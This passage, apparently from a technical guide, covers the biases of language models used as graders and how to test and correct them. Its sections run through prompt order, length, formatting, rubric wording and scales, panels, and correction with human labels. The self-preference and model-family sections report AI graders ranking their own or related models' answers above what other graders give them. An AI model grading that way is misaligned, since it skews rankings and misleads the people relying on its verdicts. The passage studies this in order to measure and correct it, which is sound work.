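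Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the layout of the prompt can reverse an annotator's preference for the first or second summary. Their annotators compared summaries of 200 science articles, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of annotator and layout, the annotator favoured the summary next to the article. When each pair was shown in both orders with the article first, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. An order test therefore has to be run with the exact prompt that will be used for grading.

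The simplest remedy is to randomise the order, which cancels the preference on average but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. A more common one is to grade both orders and call contradictory verdicts a tie. Soumik (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges* with five annotators released in 2024 and 2025. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because an annotator that picks a different answer in each order is right once, but a tie earns no credit.

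Letting the annotator declare a tie doesn't reliably help either. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of eight settings. DeepSeek V3.1 almost never chose the option, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70% with the article first. When annotators graded each criterion separately, adding both a written analysis before the verdict and the "equal" option reduced inconsistency by 44–65%. But the annotators then called 51–67% of pairs equal in both orders and consistently picked a winner in only 9–29%. An evaluator who reports a low inconsistency rate should therefore also report how often the annotator picked a winner.

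### The length of the answers

Early annotators often preferred long answers. Norman and colleagues cite work from 2023 that attributed 20–40% of variance to this preference. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. The length-controlled win rate, a correction from 2024, uses regression to remove the part of a model's win rate that length predicts.

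By contrast, the 2026 figures from Norman and colleagues show a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 annotators they tested on MT-Bench. To explain 20% of the variance, the correlation would have to be about 0.45.

However, some of the same annotators strongly preferred longer answers when Soumik held the content constant. He took 50 answers and had a model expand each to nearly three times its length without adding facts. He scored each annotator by taking the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version and subtracting the share in which it chose the shorter one.

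| Annotator | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The MT-Bench correlations are also surprisingly low given how people voted. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons. An annotator that agrees with people 83% of the time, whichever answer is longer, would choose the longer one about 63% of the time, which should produce a clearly positive correlation. In the summary experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.16 when the longer summary won only 57% of the time. The near-zero MT-Bench values may therefore come partly from how *JudgeSense* calculated them.

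A single correlation for a whole benchmark can also hide opposite effects. Suppose an annotator favours long answers on 500 essay questions, with a correlation of 0.3, and short ones on 500 coding questions, with a correlation of −0.3. If lengths and verdicts vary equally in both halves, the pooled correlation is about zero, but a wordy model would still gain on essays and lose on code. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 overall, while the correlations for individual tasks changed sign between models. The rubric matters too, since a completeness criterion may reward length and a brevity criterion may penalise it. Norman and colleagues used a single rubric and warn against applying their result to other rubrics.

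A preference for longer answers isn't always an error, because longer answers are sometimes better. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one. All five annotators chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. An evaluator with human labels can use a measure from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026): accuracy when the longer answer is right minus accuracy when the shorter one is right. An annotator with accuracies of 90% and 70% would score +20 points.

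The evaluator can also equalise the lengths before grading. Zarei and colleagues had the summarising models revise their drafts until each was close to 10% of the article's length. The longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%, which removed most of the effect. However, revision can change the content, and the comparison no longer tests whether a model chooses a sensible length.

### Formatting

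In Soumik's tests, formatting had a larger effect than length or position. He compared answers with headings, bullet points and bold text against plain prose with the same content. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the preference for formatting was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four annotators and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, and the same four annotators chose it 73–97% of the time. With so few human verdicts, the 57% has a margin of error of at least 12 points, but most of the gap is too large to be due to chance.

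Stripping the formatting before grading removes the effect, but it is unsuitable where formatting is part of the task, as in a table of results or a set of instructions. Asking the annotator to reason step by step is a weaker remedy, which lowered the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends using separate annotators for separate criteria. This is meant to stop a polished layout from raising the accuracy score.

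### The examples in the prompt

Many grading prompts contain a few worked examples with verdicts. The mix of verdicts can affect the annotator, because language models tend to repeat the most common label in their examples.

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested how the examples in a grading prompt affect an annotator's verdicts. The annotator, Llama 3.1 8B, compared a video model's answers on two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, with reference answers and accepted or rejected each one. The prompt included four examples, and the researchers varied how many had a "yes" verdict and how many had a "no". With three "yes" examples and one "no", the video model's measured accuracy was 26.8 points higher on NExT-QA and 15.6 points higher on MSVD-QA than the average with the other sets of examples. One "yes" and three "no" examples had little effect.

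Measured accuracy here is simply the share of answers that the annotator accepted. The video model also saw the examples, so its answers could have changed. To rule this out, the researchers checked 200 answers per benchmark that were identical under every prompt. Two people labelled them, and another language model settled their disagreements. These labels accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers. The published error counts give the following results for the annotator:

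| Examples | Accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 68.5% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 0.63 | 0.54 | 59.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 65.5% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 0.94 | 0.24 | 63.5% |

With mostly "yes" examples, the annotator accepted 66 wrong answers and rejected only 7 right ones. The problem isn't visible in the agreement rate, which was higher than with the first balanced set. With the other prompts, the acceptance rate was roughly correct only because the annotator accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones.

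Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this annotator already tends to answer "yes", so "yes" examples strengthen that tendency while "no" examples first have to counteract it. They did not measure this directly. The experiment also used only one small annotator and one set with mostly "yes" examples, which had a different mix of question types. An even larger majority of "no" examples might lower scores.

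An evaluator can test for this error by grading the same outputs with mostly "yes" examples, then with mostly "no" examples, and comparing the pass rates. The evaluator can correct for it by balancing the verdicts in the examples and averaging over several sets of examples. When the prompt had only one example, the choice of example moved the NExT-QA score by up to 18 points. Balancing removes the inflation but does not make the annotator accurate, as the table shows.

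### The wording of the rubric

Two wordings of the same grading question can produce different verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues had each of 25 annotators grade 880 items twice with one wording and twice with another. To separate the effect of wording from random variation, they subtracted the agreement between repeats of the same wording from the agreement between wordings.

Rewording the grading question reduced agreement by 18.1 points when annotators rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the better answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, only the losses for coherence and facts were clearly above their two-point threshold. No independent judge confirmed that the paired wordings were equivalent, so some of the loss may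 reflect differences in meaning.

Subtracting an annotator's self-agreement on reworded questions from its self-agreement on repeated ones can make a noisy annotator look stable. On coherence, Llama 3 8B agreed with itself on 100% of repeats and 66.8% of rewordings, a difference of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 67.0% of repeats and 61.6% of rewordings, a difference of only 5.4 points, because its agreement on repeats was already low. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore interpret the difference only when agreement on repeats is at least 90%.

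Taking a majority vote over repeat runs does not remove the effect of prompt wording. Yagubyan found that switching between equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Averaging over several wordings can reduce the effect, but it does not correct for an ambiguity they all share.

An annotator's verdicts can also be stable because they don't depend on the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the criterion in 1,000 health conversations and leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers only spot-checked them, so some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

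The order of items in a rubric also affects grading. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order changed which answer ranked first in 21–38% of cases, even for the least biased annotator. Shuffling the items between gradings is an easy remedy, but it doesn't help with other biases.

### The scale

A score of 4 out of 5 doesn't always mean the same as 80 out of 100, though evaluators often assume it does. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Of these scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale. Rounding to whole marks on that scale could account for 10 points at most.

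Some of the scales were deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but ordinary scales also produced different scores. The average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 97.4 with the 0–5 scale and 93.3 with the 0–10 scale. A developer who switched from the first to the second between two versions of a model could mistake the four-point drop for a decline in quality.

Changing the scale can change the grade because annotators favour certain numbers whatever the scale's limits. GPT-5-mini gave the maximum 78.9% of the time on the 0–5 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 58.5% of the time, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the annotator that an excellent answer should receive the maximum helped most where answers were clearly right or wrong. With this instruction, the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10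 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard.

A ten-point scale may also have far fewer than ten useful levels. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 could award half points when grading law essays, but it used only four values across 150 gradings. In one comparison, all 15 of its scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores bunched near the top. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the better answer a strictly higher score only about half the time.

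Random variation reduces the number of levels further. Suppose nearly all of an annotator's scores fall between 6 and 9, and repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or 0.85, so two answers must be about 1.7 points apart before a single grading of each can reliably separate them. Three levels at that distance would span 3.4 points, but the annotator's scores span only 3 points, so the ten-point scale gives only two clearly separate levels.

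*TrustJudge* (2025) recommends averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the annotator gives each one. Most methods keep only the most likely score. If an annotator gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and another answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, most methods score both as 8, but the weighted averages are 7.6 and 8.4. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities. Averaging the scores from several runs approximates the weighted average but costs more. Finer scores are not necessarily more accurate, and if the extra levels don't matter, a short scale with a description of each level is simpler.

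### Randomness between runs

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical results. In Norman and colleagues' own runs at that setting, reliability on MT-Bench ranged from 0.888 to 0.992.

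A low temperature can also hide uncertainty. Suppose an annotator gives "pass" a 55% chance and "fail" a 45% chance. At a temperature of 1, it would fail the answer in about 45 of 100 runs, while at 0 it would normally pass the answer every time. The results at 0 look reliable even though the case is just as close. Repeating some gradings at the higher temperature can identify such cases for people to check. According to Lagonsin, Google treats large variation between runs as a sign that the rubric may be ambiguous.

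### A short test battery

An evaluator can run most of these tests on about 100 outputs, or 100 pairs for the order test. People only need to check the edits, for example to confirm that padding added no information or that a reversed criterion is a true opposite. It makes sense to run the tests before the human audit, because a failed test usually means changing the prompt, and the new prompt would need its own audit.

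| Change | What should happen | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| None, with three runs of the same request | Verdicts stay the same | Disagreement between runs, as a baseline |
| Swap the two answers | The same answer wins | Flip rate, preference for a position and share of ties |
| Pad an answer or remove its formatting | Verdicts stay the same | How many verdicts change, and in which direction |
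| Reverse the balance of yes and no examples | The pass rate stays the same | Change in the pass rate |
| Reword the instructions | Verdicts stay the same | Disagreement beyond the baseline |
| Reverse the criterion | Verdicts flip | Share that flip |
| Change the scale | Converted scores and their order stay the same | Average shift and number of levels used |

With 100 outputs, a measured flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to find serious faults but not to rank similar annotators. The evaluator should also check each task's results separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in the total.

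An annotator can pass the battery without being valid, because even one that follows the rubric can be consistently wrong. If it has learned an incorrect drug dose, it will pass answers that give that dose under every wording, format and scale, and it will reverse its verdict when the criterion is reversed. Finding that error requires a reference label from someone who knows the right dose.

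## Errors caused by what is being graded

An annotator model that passes every test of its prompt can still misjudge particular answers. It may favour its own answers or those of a related model, lack the knowledge or source material to spot a mistake, or grade a quality other than the one in the rubric. These errors often affect some evaluated models more than others, so they can change rankings as well as scores.

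### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that language models could recognise their own output, such as news summaries, and favoured it. A model may be right to prefer its own answers, so anyone measuring self-preference has to separate the annotator's bias from differences in answer quality.

One way to check whether a model favors its own answers is to have other models grade the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without the models' names. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If the others rank an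 answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's rank advantage is +2.

The table compares this measure with two others for five of the models. The win rate is how often a model ranked its own answer above a rival's. The score advantage is the score it gave its own answer, from 0 to 5, minus the average score from the other models.

| Annotator | Win rate | Rank advantage | Score advantage |
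|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 positions on average. A model's win rate doesn't measure this bias, because it also depends on the quality of its answers. Claude Opus 5 nearly always put its own answer first, but the other models usually put it near the top too. Qwen 3.8 27B had a low win rate but still ranked its weak answers higher than the others did. Scores can also mislead, because some graders are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other models did but ranked them much higher, presumably because it scored the others' answers lower still.

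A model's rank advantage is limited by how highly other models already rank its answers. The published figures imply that the other models ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, while Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers at 1.04. It could have gained only about one position, and it gained nearly all of that. A model whose answers are already near the top can therefore have a strong preference for its own answers and still show only a small rank advantage.

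Hiding the authors' names does little to stop models favouring their own answers, since the models in the main test did so without seeing any names. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the average advantage fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Without the rubric, the advantage was 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. Models may favour a familiar style or way of reasoning without identifying themselves as the author. The physicians' blinded review was still incomplete, so the study shows that models disagree in favour of their own answers, but not whose ranking is right.

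Some models are instead biased against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the strongest biases towards its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that evaluators need to measure the direction of this bias for the annotator they use.

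### Related models and shared training data

Using a different model as the annotator doesn't solve the problem if it is related to the evaluated model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. An annotator from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, and no annotator graded its own output.

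Comparing how different annotators grade one family's answers is a fairer test of favouritism than comparing one annotator's support for its own family with its support for the others, because the families' answers differ in quality. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with the Qwen annotator and 54.4% with the other three. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi annotator and 42.1% with the others, so both families gained 7.6 points from a related annotator. The gains for all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adding human verdicts to the analysis did not shrink the effect. The less fair method showed Qwen favouring its own family by 16 points and Yi showing no favouritism, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest.

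These figures may understate the preference. More than half the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted every reversal as a tie. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21 points, although those pairs are not a representative sample.

Annotators may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Text from an annotator's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because a shared style could make text both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred.

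For pass/fail grading, an evaluator can estimate the effect with a regression, as in *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks. Its model has this form:

$$\text{log-odds of a fail} = \text{annotator's strictness} + \text{tendency of the evaluated model to fail} + \beta \times \text{same family}$$

The last term is 1 if the annotator and evaluated model belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. A negative *β* means annotators are more lenient towards models from their own family, after allowing for strict annotators and weak models. *CAREBench* found modest leniency of this kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The method needs several annotators to grade the same models, and it can't detect leniency that all of them share. An evaluator who has human labels can instead compare an annotator's bias on outputs from related and unrelated models.

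Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train a new model on another model's answers, and the new model can pick up features that the first one tends to score highly. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested this with student models trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash and graded by GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the annotators favoured students trained on answers from their own model family by 8.9% on the paper's leakage score. The preference remained when one student wrote the training data for another. Model names would not reveal such a link, so an evaluator has to find out what the evaluated model was trained on.

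When grading answers about images, all the annotators in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also favoured their own output, and those built on Qwen mostly favoured one another's.

### Answers that the annotator cannot check

People can miss mistakes in difficult technical answers, so their preferences are a poor test of whether an annotator can find those mistakes. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) therefore built *JudgeBench* from questions with known answers. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o, checked them automatically, and kept the questions that had both right and wrong responses. Each of the resulting 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong response. Because GPT-4o wrote both, an annotator can't choose by recognising the author, and differences in style are small.

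The table sets some of the 2025 scores beside those that Norman and colleagues reported in 2026.

| Annotator | Accuracy, 2025 study | Agreement, 2026 study | Kappa, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | – | – |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x22B | – | 65.6% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 96.4% | 0.84 |
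| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 95.6% | 0.88 |

GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Norman and colleagues' study than in Tan and colleagues', probably because the scoring changed. Tan and colleagues graded each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, while Norman and colleagues used one verdict per pair. If a verdict flips with the order, single grading still counts it as correct half the time on average. A flip rate of 20% would therefore explain the whole difference, and the average flip rate on this benchmark was 17.3%. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, an annotator that guessed at random each time would score 25%, although they give the baseline as 50%.

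The progress is still real, because the 2026 study graded all 21 annotators, from GPT-4o to the newest models, by the same rule, and their kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

Tan and colleagues found that annotators were about as accurate at judging solutions as at solving the problems themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. For GPT-4o, the figures were 54.6% and 56.6%. However, all four models tested this way were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly.

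The pairs come from questions that GPT-4o only sometimes answers correctly, so a high score doesn't show that an annotator can check a 2026 model's work. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's accuracy as an annotator fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while no other model's fell by more than about 7 points. An evaluator can repeat the procedure with the model now being evaluated, using questions with known answers that it sometimes gets wrong. This measures the annotator's sensitivity and specificity on difficult answers without new human labels.

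A reference answer makes grading easier, because the annotator only has to compare two answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer, and 0.919 when it also saw the correct answer. Part of that gain arises simply because a correct answer largely repeats the reference.

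Tools should help in a similar way. An annotator that can run a program against tests doesn't have to infer what the program does from the code alone. Tools should help most with code, where judging lagged furthest behind solving, though how much they help depends on how thorough the tests are.

### Missing evidence

An annotator can't detect some errors from the answer alone. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. Without seeing the passages, the annotator found nothing wrong with this cautious answer in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

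To measure the effect, Kumar and colleagues asked three annotators whether each of 1,100 claims had support in its source document, both with and without showing them the document. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document (a J of 0.13 to 0.17) and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it (a J of 0.55 to 0.59). If two models truly differ by 10 points, grading without the document would show a gap of less than 2 points, and grading with it would show a gap of nearly 6. A more expensive annotator did not make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was far less accurate without the document than Gemini was with it.

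A reference answer can't always replace the source. The next table shows how well Gemini 2.5 Flash found errors in news summaries when given different evidence.

| Evidence beside the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| A correct reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

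Giving the annotator a correct reference summary along with the article removed most of the benefit of giving it the article. Two good summaries can select different facts, and the annotator appears to have treated facts missing from the reference as errors. A reference therefore helps when a question has one correct answer but is risky when many answers are acceptable. The summary result comes from one dataset and one annotator, although two repeat runs gave almost the same figures.

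The wrong document can also make an annotator look more sensitive. Gemini found 61% of the errors in a set of answers when it had no source, and 76% when it had another question's source. But its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It was flagging more text, and some of the extra flags happened to be on real errors. With the true source, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer.

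Kumar and colleagues gave the annotator only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and it caught 98% as many errors as with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. On long documents, however, even the full source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

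An evaluator can test whether an annotator uses the source it is given by having it grade some well-supported answers twice, once with the right source and once with an unrelated one. Most should pass the first time and fail the second. If the verdicts hardly change, the annotator is probably relying on its own knowledge or on how plausible the answer sounds.

### Substituted criteria

An annotator can also grade the wrong property, such as fluency when the rubric specifies accuracy. An ordinary audit won't reveal this if the fluent answers in the audit set are usually accurate too. Chen and colleagues built a simple predictor that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. It matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, excluding ties, and 62.4% of the labels on RewardBench. So 67% is a fairer baseline than 50% for an annotator that agrees with people on 85%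 of MT-Bench comparisons.

A construct-validity test separates such properties by changing one at a time. The construct is the property a score is meant to measure. Suppose an annotator scores medical answers on accuracy, clarity and completeness. The scores should respond to edits as follows.

| Edit | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the correct dose with a wrong one | Falls | Same | Same |
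| Tangle the sentences but keep every fact | Same | Falls | Same |
| Delete a necessary warning | Same | Same | Falls |

If all three scores fall after every edit, the annotator is grading a general impression. If the accuracy score stays the same after the first edit, the annotator isn't checking the dose.

In the August 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, annotators missed most of the edits that made a scientific claim go beyond its evidence. They caught 38.3% of edits that widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, but only 26.2% of edits that made a claim more certain, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". Every annotator did better on scope edits than on certainty edits.

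Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for harmless edits. If a new version of a model stopped hedging, its score could therefore stay almost the same even though its claims were less justified. The annotators also differed widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 catching 56.1% of all meaningful edits and Llama 4 Scout catching 9.3%.

People have to check the edits before anyone uses them. In this study, three people reviewed the edits, and only 96 of the 190 supposedly harmless ones qualified. Some early edits padded a sentence with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. People also disagreed about whether an added explanation changed what a sentence claimed, so Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit that lengthened the text.

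Some answers earn passes without merit, so people should also read a random sample of the answers that the annotator passed.

### Panels of annotators

Evaluators often combine several annotators in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Suppose three annotators each get 10% of verdicts wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than using one annotator.

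For ratings, the benefit depends on how strongly the annotators' errors correlate. If *K* annotators have errors of the same typical size and an average correlation of *ρ*, then:

$$\frac{\text{typical error of the panel's average}}{\text{typical error of one annotator}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation for small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It averaged 0.78 among six annotators and 0.71 among a stronger group of three. According to the formula, averaging would help these annotators little.

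| Panel | Error correlation | Error compared with one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent annotators | 0 | 41% |
| The six annotators | 0.78 | 90% |
| The stronger three | 0.71 | 90% |
| Unlimited annotators | 0.78 | 88% |

Averaging these six annotators would cut the typical error by only about a tenth, whereas six independent annotators would cut it by more than half. Adding more annotators with the same correlation would make almost no difference. The calculation leaves out any constant bias they share, which averaging cannot remove. Larger models' errors may be less correlated, but the study did not test panels of larger models.

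A panel of annotators can do worse than its best member. Across ten tests, scores from an equally weighted panel had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with human ratings, compared with 0.34 for the best single annotator in each test. Liu and colleagues' method, which learns how much weight to give each annotator on each answer, reached 0.38, although its lead over the best single annotator could be due to chance. In one translation test, removing four of the six annotators and retraining raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.16. In another, the specialised translation metric COMET had a correlation of 0.43 alone, but a learned panel that included it reached only 0.16.

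Learning how to combine annotators also uses up human labels. Seven annotators that each pass or fail an answer can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, so an audit set of 200 answers has fewer than two answers per combination on average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared simple weighting with a full table that estimates the right answer for every combination. Simple weighting had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, clearly so in 11. The full table worked well once there were enough labels to fill it in artificial data where the right answer depended on how six annotators' verdicts combined.

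Panel members can also bias the result towards models related to them. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced a panel balanced across four families with one in which an annotator was related to one of the two models being compared. But choosing annotators from different companies doesn't guarantee a good panel. In *JudgeMoE*, three annotators from different families did worse than three stronger annotators, two of which were Gemma models. An evaluator should therefore compare possible panels on the audit set, check how strongly their annotators' errors correlate, and keep an extra annotator only if it improves the result on labelled answers that were not used to choose the panel.

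## Correcting the score with human labels

The audit set shows how the annotator's verdicts differ from people's, so an evaluator can also use it to correct the score for the average effect of the annotator's mistakes. One approach uses the annotator's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true pass rate from the measured one. Another takes the annotator's average verdict on the audit set, subtracts people's average verdict, and then subtracts that difference from the score.

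The annotator in the running example had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on an audit set of 200 answers. It now grades 2,000 more answers from the same model and passes 1,600, or 80%. The evaluator wants to know what share of the model's answers people would pass.

### Working back from the error rates

The observed pass rate is J times the true rate, plus the share of wrong answers that the annotator passes. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

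$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - (1-\text{specificity})}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It first subtracts the 30% that this annotator would give a model with no right answers. It then divides by J, because the annotator shrinks every true difference to 0.6 of its size. In the example, the estimate is (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 83.3%.

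The formula can give impossible results. If the annotator had passed only 25% of the new answers, the estimate would be −8%. This happens when sampling error pushes the observed rate below the measured false-pass rate, or when the error rates have changed since the audit. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 100%.

### Subtracting the measured bias

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score by subtracting the annotator's average bias, without needing sensitivity or specificity. On the audit set, the annotator passed 78% of answers and people passed 80%, so the bias is −2 points. Subtracting that from the annotator's 80% pass rate on the new answers gives 82%. The method also works for ratings, since it only compares averages.

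PPI has a weakness, which is that the bias estimate is itself noisy. The annotator disagrees with people on 14% of answers, and 200 answers don't determine the balance of those disagreements very precisely. With a poor annotator, the corrected score can be less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ:

$$\text{score} = \text{people's rate}_{\text{audit}} + \lambda \times (\text{annotator's rate}_{\text{new}} - \text{annotator's rate}_{\text{audit}})$$

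Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. If the evaluator fixes λ in advance, the estimate is unbiased for any λ, so the choice affects only precision.

The term in brackets compares the annotator's pass rate on the audit set with its pass rate on the larger sample. If the audit set happens to contain too many wrong answers, people's pass rate on it will be too low, and the annotator's probably will be too. If so, the annotator's pass rate will be higher on the larger sample, and the formula raises the estimate. How far to raise it depends on how closely the annotator's verdicts follow people's.

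### How PPI++ chooses the weight

For an average score, the weight with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{covariance of human and annotator labels}}{\text{variance of annotator labels} \times (1 + n/N)}$$

where *n* is the number of audited answers and *N* the number of new ones. In the example, both people and the annotator passed 72% of the audited answers. The covariance is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.096, and the variance is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. With *n*/*N* = 0.1, the weight is about 0.51, and the PPI++ estimate is 80% + 0.51 × 2 points = 81.0%. (Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the variance from both samples together, which would give a weight of 0.54 and an estimate of 81.1%.)

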